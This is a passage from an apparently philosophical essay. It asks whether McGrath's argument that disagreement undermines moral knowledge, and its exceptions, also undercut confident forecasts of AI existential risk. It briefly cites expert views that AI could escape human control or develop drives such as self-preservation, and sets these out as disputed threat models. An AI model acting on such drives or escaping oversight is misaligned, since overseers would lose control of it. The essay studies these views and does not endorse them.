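The Millennium Prize forecasts show how this happens among experts. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Many panellists who gave high probabilities cited this remark, and it was the biggest influence on Mayland's forecast. Their confidence therefore depended heavily on whether one executive was a reliable source. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis then came from a different company. Hassabis had reportedly meant a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equations,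 although The Week mentions an AI-assisted solution to those as well.

People can also rely on a common source without copying anyone's answer, and they may then share the kind of error that, as Lewis noted, averaging can't remove. The tournament forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI was such an error. Superforecasters learn to start with base rates, so if base rates are a poor guide to AI, most of them will be wrong together. Many worried researchers have learned from the same few writers to compare advanced AI to a more intelligent species, and if that comparison is bad, most of them will have been misled too.

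## If disagreement undermines moral beliefs, does it undermine empirical ones?

The arguments for moving towards a peer's view apply to restaurant bills and weather forecasts as much as to abortion. Yet people usually treat disagreement as a bigger threat in ethics than in science. After centuries of argument about the death penalty, you might conclude that nobody knows whether it is wrong, but hardly anyone concludes from the popularity of creationism that nobody knows how old the earth is. Sarah McGrath, who devised the train example, defends this difference in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). If she is right, empirical beliefs, including Ines's and Paul's, might remain justified despite the kinds of disagreement that undermine moral beliefs.

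### McGrath's argument

McGrath is concerned with the moral questions that people argue about most, such as whether abortion, the death penalty and eating meat are permissible, and how much we have to give to people in dire need. With a clarification that Cosker-Rowland adds, her argument is:

1. If someone disagrees with you about a claim, and you have no more disagreement-independent reason to think that she is mistaken than to think that you are, then you do not know that the claim is true.
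2. On controversial moral questions, you have no more disagreement-independent reason to think that the people who disagree with you are mistaken than to think that you are.
3. So your beliefs about controversial moral questions are not knowledge.

Premise 1 is a form of conciliationism, which McGrath takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and supports with the train example.

She supports premise 2 by arguing that when similar creatures in similar circumstances disagree widely about whether things have some property, creatures of that kind are probably bad at detecting it. If people with normal hearing sat in the same room and couldn't agree whether a faint tone was playing, you would conclude that human hearing isn't good enough to tell. Moral opinion is often divided this way. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* cites surveys in which Americans split almost evenly on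 abortion, the death penalty and physician-assisted suicide. Professional study doesn't seem to help much. Among tenured moral philosophers, 35% favoured theories based on duties, 23% on consequences and 12% on virtues, while 30% preferred something else.

The conclusion leaves open whether there are moral truths, and some of your controversial beliefs may well be true. But Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, finds premise 2 more troubling than the conclusion. You can sensibly act on a belief that falls a little short of knowledge, but if you have as much reason to suspect that you are wrong as that your opponents are, it is hard to see why you should act on your view rather than theirs.

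### Why empirical knowledge is supposed to survive

People also dispute plenty of facts, so McGrath needs to explain why her argument doesn't destroy most empirical knowledge. She allows two exceptions.

One exception is for wide consensus. If nearly everyone agrees with you, you have a reason, independent of the disagreement itself, to think that the few who don't are mistaken. Suppose 20 equally competent friends work out a restaurant bill and 19 of them get your answer. The other friend has probably made a mistake. This is why you can know that there is a world outside your mind, although a few philosophers have denied it.

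The other exception is for beliefs that experts support. Many people reject evolution, but you can know that humans evolved from other species because the experts agree that they did. McGrath adds that you must be able to identify the experts by an independent and uncontroversial check. For example, you can compare weather forecasters' past forecasts with the weather that followed, which nobody seriously disputes. So you can find out that forecasters are better than you at predicting the weather without knowing any meteorology.

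McGrath thinks nothing like this is possible for moral philosophers or priests, because we have no agreed list of right answers to compare with theirs. Almost everyone accepts certain moral claims, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun. But a test made up of those claims couldn't pick out who is better at the hard questions, because almost everyone would pass it.

The consensus exception also has an awkward consequence for moral beliefs. If other people's moral judgement is as good as yours, a large majority against you is strong evidence that you are wrong. Sherman mentions a 2014 Gallup poll in which large majorities of Americans considered human cloning and polygamy immoral. He tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with cloning, and McGrath's position would require him to become confident of the opposite. It would also have required an opponent of slavery, in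 a society where most people accepted it, to become confident that slavery was acceptable.

King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that premise 2 is poorly supported and probably false. According to Sherman, McGrath conceded to him that abolitionists had good reason to think money had skewed their opponents' moral judgement. There was no independent check on this, but financial interests distort judgement about many other things. McGrath still doubted that anyone could name a present-day moral controversy in which one side clearly relies on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias.

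### Companions in guilt

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are moral facts, suggested in 1977 that his opponents' best reply was to look for "companions in guilt", other beliefs that his objections to morality would also undermine. If we clearly should keep those beliefs, something must be wrong with the objections.

Cowie and Rowland explain in their *Introduction* to a 2019 collection on the subject that an argument of this kind makes two claims. The companionship claim is that the objection also applies to the other beliefs. The costliness claim is that giving up those beliefs would be too implausible. For example, some philosophers argue that we can't know moral facts because such facts have no location and can't affect our senses. Numbers have no location either, so if this objection worked, we apparently couldn't know that seven is a prime number.

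An opponent could deny the companionship claim on the ground that science depends on mathematics, and that this gives mathematical beliefs indirect support that moral beliefs lack. Or they could deny the costliness claim and conclude that we have no mathematical knowledge either, in which case an argument meant to defend moral beliefs would extend the doubt to mathematics. Even a successful companions-in-guilt argument shows only that the objection has a false premise, without identifying which one.

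Jason Decker and Daniel Groll used this strategy against McGrath in 2013. They argued that her premises, even with both exceptions, imply that people lack empirical knowledge they obviously have.

### The age of the earth

Evolutionary biologists hold that the earth is at least millions of years old, while young-earth creationists hold that it is between 6,000 and 10,000 years old. There are too many creationists for the consensus exception to apply, so McGrath has to rely on the experts. But creationists think their pastors, not biologists, are the experts on this question.

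The fossil record is the obvious independent check, but it can't settle whether scientists or young-earth pastors are more reliable. Some pastors say that God planted the fossils to make the earth look older than it is, and if that were true, the fossils would look exactly as they do. Other checks have a similar problem. Scientists can test some dating methods on objects whose age we know from written records, but those records go back only about 5,000 years. A young-earth pastor can accept all of those results and still reject what scientists say about earlier times.

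So McGrath's view seems to imply that nobody knows the earth is more than 10,000 years old. Cosker-Rowland accepted this objection in a 2017 survey, *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, but defended McGrath two years later by proposing another exception.

This exception depends on parsimony, the principle that we should not believe in new kinds of things without need. Chemists once explained burning with a substance called phlogiston. When Lavoisier found that oxygen could explain the same observations, he was justified in rejecting phlogiston, even though many others still believed in it. Without a principle like this, it would also be hard to justify disbelief in Sasquatch. Cosker-Rowland therefore proposes that if two views are otherwise equally good, but yours requires fewer kinds of things to exist, you have a reason, independent of the disagreement, to think the other side is mistaken.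 The planted-fossil theory requires a supernatural being, and it explains nothing that an old earth doesn't.

A critic might ask for an independent check on the parsimony principle itself. Cosker-Rowland replies that wide agreement is enough, since McGrath already accepts consensus as a reason. Religious thinkers including William of Ockham and Thomas Aquinas defended such principles, and Cosker-Rowland knows of no young-earth creationist who rejects them.

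That is a good defence of the principle, but people who accept it can still disagree about how it applies. Suppose a Christian geologist argues with a young-earth pastor. Both already believe in God, so the pastor's theory doesn't add a new kind of thing to what they both accept. The geologist could still object that the theory is needlessly complicated. Cosker-Rowland suggests there might be a broader exception for whoever has the simpler explanation, but thinks the exception may have to apply only when the other side agrees that the explanation is simpler.

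Another objection concerns the philosopher George Berkeley, who held that only minds and their ideas exist. Because his theory does without matter, the exception might seem to let his followers know that there is no material world, if they are right. Cosker-Rowland answers that Berkeley's theory has other problems, so it is not otherwise equal to the view that matter exists.

This answer makes the exception much narrower than it first appears. In most disputes, people also disagree about whether the two views are otherwise equally good. The dispute over fossils is unusual because the pastor's theory is built to predict the same observations as the biologist's. The exception would also rarely help with moral beliefs, because two people who disagree about eating meat, for example, usually believe that the same kinds of things exist.

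### Vos Savant and the three doors

In 1990 a reader sent the puzzle now known as the Monty Hall problem to Marilyn vos Savant's column in the American magazine *Parade*. You are on a game show with three closed doors. One has a car behind it, and the other two have goats. You choose a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch to the remaining door. Should you switch?

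Vos Savant answered that you should switch. Your first choice is right one time in three, and then switching loses. The other two times, you have picked a goat, so the host has to open the only other door with a goat, and the car must be behind the door he leaves closed. Switching therefore wins two times in three.

Many people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to vos Savant to say she was wrong. They said that two doors were left, so each had a one-in-two chance. That would be correct if the host opened one of the other two doors at random. In 300 such games, you would pick the car in 100 and see a goat every time. In the other 200, the host would reveal the car in 100 and a goat in 100. Your first choice would therefore be right in half of the 200 games in which you saw a goat. Switching is better because the host knows where the car is, and vos Savant based her argument on this.

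The controversy died down only after *Parade* collected the results of about 1,000 experiments in schools, which showed that she was right. Decker and Groll ask whether she knew the answer before then. She had no consensus behind her, many experts disagreed with her, and nobody had yet run the tests. On McGrath's view, she didn't know. Decker and Groll find this implausible, since she had a correct argument and understood it.

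Vos Savant's answer to the Monty Hall problem is a less clear case than the age of the earth. Kelly's mathematician also had a sound proof, but should have become less confident when several colleagues rejected it. Still, vos Savant's argument was short enough for anyone to check by listing the possibilities, and it would be odd if many letters that ignored it could stop her from knowing the answer.

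### Who is more likely to have gone wrong?

Cosker-Rowland's defence of McGrath begins with a different train example. Two people have to catch the same train to appear in court. One has studied the timetable repeatedly, checks it again that morning and believes the other has been just as careful. She reaches the platform ten minutes early, finds nobody there and calls her companion, who says the train doesn't leave for another hour. It seems she can still know when it leaves.

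Christensen and Lackey explain that two people who have both checked a timetable extremely carefully will hardly ever disagree about it. If they do disagree, it is more likely that one of them was careless, is drunk or is lying. The woman on the platform can be fairly sure that none of these is true of her, but less sure about her companion.

Suppose careful checking goes wrong once in 10,000 times, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that something of this sort is wrong with her companion and a 0.1% chance that it is wrong with her. When they disagree, the odds are about 9 to 1 that her companion made the mistake. Her companion may be able to reason in the same way, as Cosker-Rowland acknowledges, so each could reasonably believe that the other made the mistake.

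The result depends on how rarely careful people make mistakes. If they made mistakes 20% of the time, the extra chance that someone was drunk or lying would make almost no difference, and the odds would be close to even.

Cosker-Rowland argues that vos Savant's position was like that of the woman on the platform. As Cosker-Rowland describes the letters, vos Savant's critics asserted that each door had a one-in-two chance without discussing the effect of the host's knowledge or answering her objections to their view. She could also explain their mistake, since the correct answer is so counterintuitive that people easily underestimate the effect of the host's knowledge. Her critics couldn't explain her answer the same way, because nobody finds two in three intuitive.

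The resulting exception has two parts. You have a disagreement-independent reason to think the other person is mistaken if:

- you have arguments for your view and against hers that nobody has answered, although people have had a good chance to; and
- you have an explanation of her error, and you know of no similarly plausible explanation of how you might have gone wrong.

This would also cover some everyday knowledge. In an example from the philosopher Errol Lord, you have moved into a flat and keep getting post for a previous tenant called Adams. A postal worker who sorts it believes Adams still lives there. You know he doesn't, and she would presumably agree if you told her you live there.

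One worry is that the exception lets you use your own argument, which the independence requirement forbids. Cosker-Rowland distinguishes the content of an argument from the fact that nobody has answered it. Vos Savant believed in switching because of what the host knows, not because her critics had failed to reply.

The distinction is useful but harder to apply than it sounds, because the mathematicians thought they *had* answered her. You could work through the puzzle and conclude that they hadn't, but you would be relying on the disputed reasoning again. A better check in this case is to read the letters and see whether they mentioned the host's knowledge, which anyone could do without first deciding who was right. When each side has replied to the other at length, there is no such simple way to check whether the replies succeed.

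Your arguments might also be unanswered only because few people have looked at them. A philosopher with a new argument about cloning should expect a clever graduate student to find a flaw in it soon. This concern doesn't apply to vos Savant, whose argument had attracted much hostile attention from people qualified to refute it.

### Could the new exception protect moral beliefs too?

If anyone with a good argument could claim this exception, McGrath's case against moral knowledge would fail. Cosker-Rowland thinks few people could claim it for a controversial moral belief. Arguments about abortion and the death penalty have received many replies, and each side can usually offer an explanation of why the other is wrong. A specialist working on a new question in applied ethics might qualify for a while.

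Careful, sober and well-informed people often disagree about morality, so a disagreement is poor evidence that one of them has been careless or isn't thinking straight. Decker and Groll had argued that if very careful checking can justify holding your view, so can the ordinary checking people do before forming a moral opinion. Cosker-Rowland replies that we regularly see friends and students do this ordinary checking and reach opposite conclusions. The same reply would apply to any factual question on which careful people often disagree.

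Sherman tries to meet McGrath's challenge to name a current moral controversy in which one side is at a disadvantage. He argues that most opponents of same-sex marriage and of equality between men and women hold their views dogmatically, inherited them from the status quo, and have biases that most supporters have learned to guard against. If he is right, supporters needn't regard most opponents as peers.

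*The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* finds this unconvincing. Many supporters of equality are dogmatic too. Opposing the status quo doesn't show that someone is reliable. If it did, egoists could claim the same advantage for their belief that we should care only about ourselves. And learning about biases doesn't necessarily free people from them. Sherman may well be right about the two moral questions, but most of his explanation of error, unlike vos Savant's, can also be used against his own side.

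### Does it matter if the argument spreads?

Some philosophers think critics make too much of companions-in-guilt arguments. In *Against overgeneralisation objections to the argument from moral disagreement*, Pölzler (2020) concludes that these arguments probably fail, though he thinks some of the relevant empirical questions need more study. Unlike McGrath, he is discussing the argument that persistent moral disagreement is best explained by there being no objective moral truths.

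You can fairly easily stop that argument from applying to geology by saying that religious commitment explains the dispute about the earth's age better than the absence of any truth about it does. This helps McGrath less, because her argument already grants that there may be a truth. She has to explain how you can know which side has found it.

Other sceptics are willing to extend the argument beyond morality. Dixon (2021), in *Moral disagreement scepticism leveled*, notes that Brian Leiter accepts this consequence of his own version and doubts that it is implausible. Many conciliationists likewise conclude that we know very little philosophy. Such a conclusion is much easier to accept about philosophy, where the experts have disagreed for centuries, than about the age of the earth.

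Dixon argues that sceptics still face a problem, because ethicists persistently disagree about whether they have moral knowledge. If such disagreement is enough to rule out knowledge, sceptics don't know that ethicists lack moral knowledge. Elga argues that a basic rule about what to believe has to exempt itself from its own advice. But the sceptic can't use this exemption, because "ethicists do not know whether abortion is permissible" is the sceptic's conclusion, not a basic rule. As with the similar objection to conciliationism, though, the conclusion could still be true, and the objection is weaker against a sceptic who only thinks it likely.

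### Vavova on who your moral peers are

In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, Vavova (2014) accepts conciliationism but thinks it threatens far fewer moral beliefs than McGrath supposes. One of her reasons builds on Elga's point that people who disagree very deeply have little basis for regarding each other as peers.

She imagines three people who disagree with you about abortion. One agrees with you about every other moral question, and another is a political opponent who disagrees with you about many of them. The third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about all of them. You have good reason to regard the first as a peer but no reason to regard Clarisse as one, because you and she share almost no moral beliefs that you could use to judge her reliability.

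McGrath could answer that you have no independent reason to think Clarisse is *worse* than you at moral judgement either, and premise 1 requires you to have one. Vavova therefore rejects that way of stating conciliationism. On her version, you must revise your belief only if you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely as you to be right.

To show that the stricter version is too demanding, Vavova imagines Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything. You and Zelda share no beliefs that you could use to show that you are more reliable, so the stricter version would require you to doubt all your beliefs. Philosophers have long worried that we can't justify our beliefs from scratch, but that worry doesn't depend on anyone actually disagreeing with us. She makes the same objection to King's suggestion that you need a reason to think you are better placed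 than the other person.

Her version also handles the disagreement about the age of the earth without relying on parsimony. If a biologist sets aside fossils and the scientific assumptions that a pastor rejects, she has little left to judge his reliability on the question, so she has no good reason to regard him as a peer. But this doesn't explain how vos Savant kept her knowledge, because she and the mathematicians agreed about almost all of mathematics, and their qualifications were a strong reason to take them seriously. Her case still requires something like Cosker-Rowland's exception.

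Vavova's version of conciliationism doesn't apply when you can't tell how reliable someone is. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that if there is no answer to how far you should trust the other person, there should be no answer to how confident you should be in the disputed belief. Vavova replies that conciliationism is a rule for one kind of evidence, and that when it doesn't apply, the rest of your evidence determines what you should believe. Her reply is reasonable, but it has the same drawback as Elga's treatment of abortion, which is that the more someone disagrees with you, the less you have to concede to them.

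Vavova accepts that conciliationism still requires suspending judgement in some disagreements, such as those between friends who share most of their moral views but differ about euthanasia. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* adds that such friends can differ over basic principles, for instance about the moral status of animals. Vavova doesn't find suspending judgement absurd in these cases, because the evidence on hard moral questions is murky and people's interests and loyalties easily distort their judgement. The friends should therefore have been cautious even before they met anyone who disagreed.

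She also points out that many apparently moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may agree about what would justify the death penalty but disagree about whether it deters murder. If they have to suspend judgement about deterrence, they can still keep their moral principles.

This reduces the doubt about moral beliefs by moving some of it to empirical ones. Vavova herself says that on such questions we can't work out what the world is like. With deterrence, we may know that crime statistics are the relevant evidence and who the better statisticians are, but there may be too much data to assess, or politics may bias the people assessing it. McGrath's exceptions don't help if equally good statisticians reach different conclusions, because there is then neither a consensus nor a body of experts who agree. Although the question is empirical, nobody can settle it with a simple check,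 the way a timetable settles when a train leaves.

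## Do the exceptions for empirical knowledge cover AI risk predictions?

The dispute about AI catastrophe resembles the one about whether the death penalty deters murder, since nobody can simply check the answer to either. McGrath's argument is about knowledge, so it applies more naturally to Ines's and Paul's beliefs than to their exact figures. Suppose Ines believes that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is substantial, meaning at least 10%, and Paul believes that it is negligible, meaning below 1%. They would both be wrong if the evidence supported 3%. So even if Ines found a good reason to think Paul is wrong, people who put the risk between 1% and 10% would still disagree with her.

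On McGrath's view, with Cosker-Rowland's additions, a disputed belief can remain knowledge in four ways. It could have a wide consensus behind it, or the support of experts whose reliability we can check. It could require fewer new kinds of things to exist than its rival does. Or its holder could have arguments the other side hasn't answered and a good explanation of that side's error.

### Consensus and expert support

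Neither Ines's belief nor Paul's has support close to 19 friends out of 20. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of the researchers gave 10% or more and about a quarter gave 1% or less. The remaining quarter agreed with neither Ines nor Paul. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 academic papers for the assumptions behind predictions of existential catastrophe, and describe the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested.

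Weaker claims have more support. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since someone who puts the risk at 2% can think it deserves attention and also think that most warnings exaggerate it. Ines can't conclude that the risk is at least 10% just because experts agree that it deserves attention, and Paul could agree with them without giving up his view.

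Expert support is more promising for near-term forecasts, because the 2025 accuracy study provides an independent check on them, and the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. No comparable check exists for extinction forecasts, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating the risk.

Paul can accept that AI experts predict test scores better than superforecasters do, but deny that this makes them better at predicting extinction. His position resembles the young-earth pastor's view of dating methods, but it is much more reasonable. Geologists have good reason to think that the processes behind their dating methods worked the same way 10,000 years ago as they did 5,000 years ago. There is no similar reason to think that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting extinction.

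*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It argues that you should trust a doctor over an eight-year-old to read a medical scan, but might give their predictions of an apocalypse equal weight, because forecasts that look more than a decade ahead and depend on several assumptions concern something unknowable. This is an exaggeration, since knowing about AI and governments should help at least a little, and a child knows almost nothing about either. But the essay has a good point, because surgeons can often find out whether a doctor read a scan correctly, and nobody can yet check a prediction about 2100.

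The two sides also disagree about who the experts are, as biologists and creationists do. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes many sceptics as "wrong experts", who know how to build AI but have not specialised in making it safe. A sceptic can reply that safety researchers are experts on theories that nobody has tested. Without a check that both sides accept, neither can cite expert support to show that the other is mistaken.

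### Is superintelligence a new kind of thing?

The parsimony exception might seem to favour Paul. Ines predicts a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and nothing like that has ever existed. Paul's view apparently requires only familiar things such as computers, companies and governments. If we can reject Sasquatch because we don't need it to explain anything, perhaps we can reject superintelligence too.

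However, many sceptics, including those in the 2023 project, also expect AI to surpass humans this century, so they can't accuse Ines of inventing an unnecessary entity.

Parsimony is also a principle about explanation. Lavoisier could do without phlogiston because oxygen already explained burning. Ines predicts that people will build a superintelligence, based on what they have already built and are trying to build next. She isn't using it to explain anything that has happened. Someone who predicted the atomic bomb in the early 1940s was also predicting a new kind of object, but known physics suggested that such a bomb was possible, so its novelty was no reason to reject the prediction.

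It is also unclear which side's prediction is stranger. Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool, like other software, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others expect future AI to be more like a species and to develop drives such as self-preservation. An artificial agent with its own drives would be new. Optimists may be right that AI need not have such drives, but a superintelligence without them would also be new, since the most intelligent beings we know of, humans, have many.

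A sceptic might instead argue that predictions of doom need more assumptions. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes the complaint that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail. A chain of uncertain steps is less likely than any one of its steps, but you can describe safety as a chain too. One pessimistic argument in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues is that a complex system works only if many things go right, while a single failure can break it. Which story needs more assumptions depends on what you expect to happen by default. Ines and Paul disagree about that, so Cosker-Rowland's broader exception for simpler explanations probably doesn't help either of them.

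### Has either side left an argument unanswered?

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents the case for worry and some of the main replies. One argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to get their way. One reply is that it's unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. This reply addresses a central premise of the argument, whereas vos Savant's critics ignored what the host knew.

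Sceptics' arguments have also met with objections. In the podcast study, LeCun argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures against their dangers. Yampolskiy would answer that this history is a poor guide, because an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. LeCun also thinks that many good AI systems could keep any failure from becoming irreversible, which Yampolskiy would dispute. The two men spoke in separate interviews rather than debating each other, but each addressed the other's main point.

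Even an unanswered argument might not be enough for the exception to apply. Cosker-Rowland defends the exception partly by claiming that constructing arguments for and against a view is a highly reliable method, at least in subjects where we can check its results independently. The school experiments provided such a check for vos Savant. Nobody has shown that careful argument reliably predicts events 70 years ahead, and the sceptics in the 2023 project doubted that it does. Paul's arguments from history are also untested on events of this kind.

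### How each side explains the other's mistake

When a long discussion doesn't settle a disagreement, people often look for a psychological explanation. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, gives the example of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, who talked at length about politics without resolving their differences. Putnam concluded that a mixture of emotions and judgements kept Nozick from seeing certain things.

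Ines and Paul can each do the same, and almost every explanation that one of them might give has a counterpart on the other side:

| Source of error | Why sceptics might be wrong | Why worried people might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | The idea of extinction is frightening, and people don't want to think their work is dangerous | Trying to save humanity makes a person's work feel important |
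| Commercial interest | AI companies benefit if people think their products are safe | Companies can use fear to advertise how powerful AI is, and safety organisations need donations |
| Group selection | People who fear AI are less likely to make a career of building it | People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers |
| Expectations about change | People tend to assume the world will stay much as it is | People are drawn to dramatic stories about the end of the world |
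| Missing knowledge | Many AI experts don't know the arguments about safety | Some safety researchers know less about how current systems work |

These pairs may not be equally plausible, and Ballantyne suggests a way to judge them. To discount someone as biased, you need reason to think that some factor tends to distort judgement on the subject and that it applies to this person, and you must know of nothing that counteracts it. For example, you can no longer assume that a father is biased about his son's playing once you learn that he is a professional music judge trained to avoid favouritism.

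Commercial interest explains little of the wider disagreement, though it is a good reason to be wary of an executive who says the company's product is harmless. Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Academics usually have less money at stake than people in industry, yet their answers were much closer to industry's than to the safety researchers'. The sample was small, with at most about ten safety researchers, but the superforecasters, who had no obvious financial interest in AI, also gave low estimates.

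Group selection has the same limitation. It helps to explain why safety researchers are so worried, and most of those in Field's survey came through a single fellowship programme. But AI Impacts chose its researchers for publishing at AI conferences, not for working on safety, and half of them still put the risk at 10% or more. Paul can't attribute all of their answers to a social movement.

Missing knowledge looks more one-sided. Field found that sceptical experts tended to know less about safety concepts, but also that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning. This comparison seems to favour the worried side, because the safety concepts were about the disputed question itself, while the machine learning terms included some such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. However, people who accept a theory usually know its vocabulary best. Astrologers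 know more astrological terms than astronomers do, and this doesn't make them more reliable. In any case, Ines can't explain Paul's view by missing knowledge, since he can state her arguments fairly.

Ines's best explanation is that sceptics expect too little change, because independent evidence supports it. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, and anyone can check this without first deciding how dangerous AI is. This gives her a reason, independent of the disagreement, to think some low risk estimates are too low. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the superforecasters' risk estimates stayed low even after they began to expect faster progress.

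Paul might reply that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to count a prediction of extinction that had come true. The failures show that people can be confident about doom for bad reasons, but not that Ines's reasons are bad.

Neither explanation is as one-sided as vos Savant's, because Ines and Paul both know of several ways they could have gone wrong.

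Another problem is that Cosker-Rowland's condition requires only that you *know of* no similarly plausible explanation of your own error. According to *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, people readily notice bias in others but sometimes miss it in themselves, across cultures and in serious matters such as medicine and investing. Someone could therefore satisfy the condition just by not looking hard. A safer condition would require that you have looked for such an explanation as carefully as a critic would.

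The exception can still apply to particular people. Ines can discount someone whose only reason for dismissing the risk was that AI would never do original mathematics, and Paul can discount someone who was certain that AI would end the world by 2025. But neither can use the exception to discount the other side as a whole.

### A companions-in-guilt argument for AI risk

If none of the exceptions applies, McGrath's principle implies that Ines doesn't know the risk is substantial. She could answer with a companions-in-guilt argument of her own:

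1. If disagreement undermines Ines's belief, it also undermines every other belief about the distant future that informed people dispute and no exception protects.
2. These include many confident beliefs about AI's long-term effect on jobs or the chance of nuclear war this century, as well as Paul's belief that the risk from AI is negligible.
3. We clearly should keep at least some of these beliefs.
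4. So disagreement doesn't undermine Ines's belief.

The first two premises, which make up the companionship claim, are fairly strong. In the dispute about jobs, optimists expect new kinds of work to replace what AI takes over, as happened with earlier technologies. Pessimists expect this pattern to break because AI can do cognitive work. Koçak and colleagues found that forecasts accounted for 48% of the basic points of conflict in this dispute, compared with 26% for existential risk. If disagreement undermines disputed forecasts, it also undermines confident predictions about jobs. Paul's belief is an even closer companion, because it answers the same question as Ines's and fails the same tests.

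The third premise, the costliness claim, is much weaker. It would be absurd to say that nobody knows the earth is more than 10,000 years old, because the evidence is overwhelming, but many experts would readily agree that nobody knows whether AI will leave most people without work in 2100. In the Nordic poll, some experts said much the same about AI catastrophe when they declined to give a probability.

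The exceptions to McGrath's principle protect most of the beliefs about the future that we obviously should keep. The argument would be stronger if the principle undermined these beliefs too. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2090, and their record provides an independent check. If a small sect announces that the world will end next year, the consensus against it is a good reason to think the sect is mistaken. If a large part of the population expects God to end the world this century, the parsimony exception might allow a non-believer to reject the prediction, much as it allows a biologist to reject the claim that fossils were planted.

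Suspending judgement causes practical problems, because governments need some view of the future to plan for pensions, power stations or AI. But they can plan without knowing which forecast is right, just as a family can sensibly buy fire insurance without believing that its house will burn down. Ines could stop claiming to know that the risk is substantial and still think it likely enough to justify precautions.

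A critic can therefore reverse the argument and give up the companion beliefs too, as Cowie and Rowland point out. That would be unreasonable if the companion were a belief about the age of the earth, but it is sensible when the companions are disputed predictions about 2100.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) also discusses sceptical arguments that undermine their own premises. This is less of a problem for critics of AI risk predictions, whose evidence is that informed people disagree and that nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Both claims are about the present, so doubts about long-range forecasts don't affect them.

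The companionship claim still implies that if disagreement prevents Ines from knowing that the risk is substantial, it also prevents Paul from knowing that it is negligible. If neither of them knows, the right conclusion is that the size of the risk is uncertain, not that it is small.

### Is morality special after all?

A defender of moral beliefs could also use AI risk to argue that a belief needs a consensus or an independent check to withstand disagreement, even if it is empirical. Beliefs about AI risk are empirical, yet none of the exceptions protects them. By contrast, nearly everyone accepts that pain is bad and that parents should take care of their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions research suggesting clear majority views on several disputed questions in applied ethics. Some moral beliefs are therefore better supported in this way than some empirical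 ones.

McGrath could accept this, because she never claimed that disagreement leaves every empirical belief intact. Cosker-Rowland notes that her reasoning may also apply to much of philosophy. The comparison shows that disagreement can prevent knowledge in subjects other than ethics, but it doesn't show that anyone has knowledge about abortion or the death penalty after all.

Ethics may still differ from AI forecasting in whether disagreement can end. Mackie thought that scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, and that moral disagreement has a different explanation. Disagreement about AI predictions fits his description of science well. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would continue even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope for, and they dispute how much moral disagreement is radical. Derek Parfit thought it too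 early to rule out agreement in ethics, because people have practised non-religious moral philosophy for only a fairly short time.

Evidence should help narrow many disagreements about AI. Koçak and colleagues note that people can update their forecasts as events unfold, and that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. For example, experiments could show whether more capable systems become harder to correct. Koçak and colleagues also warn that these disputes could turn into conflicts of identity and values, which would be harder to resolve with evidence. Some of the evidence will also arrive too late, because only a catastrophe could show beyond doubt that one was possible.

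Feldman, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the doubt that conciliationism supports "a kind of contingent real-world skepticism". It is doubt about what people know now, and it leaves open that they could find out later. That possibility makes it easier to accept that nobody yet knows how large the risk from AI is, and it is a good reason to do more research. But it doesn't give Ines or Paul knowledge today. If you and Alice disagree about when the train leaves, you don't know the answer just because you could check the timetable later.

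## What do sceptics conclude from the disagreement?

If neither Ines nor Paul knows how large the risk is, a sceptic might conclude that nobody has a probability worth using. Many sceptics say the risk is low, and some say the highest estimates are inflated because of who makes them. These three claims need different evidence. The first two are also hard to combine, because someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk has no grounds for calling it small.

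*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts that have low confidence scores, and also that attention to existential risk distracts from harms we can observe today. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, though people often infer it. Attention to existential risk is a distraction only if the risk is small or nobody can do anything about it, and dismissing the forecasts shows neither.

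### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They accept that you can give a probability to an event that can happen only once. But they object that a government that limits people's freedom has to justify this to those who disagree, so it needs forecasts it can explain. They consider three ways to justify a forecast and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

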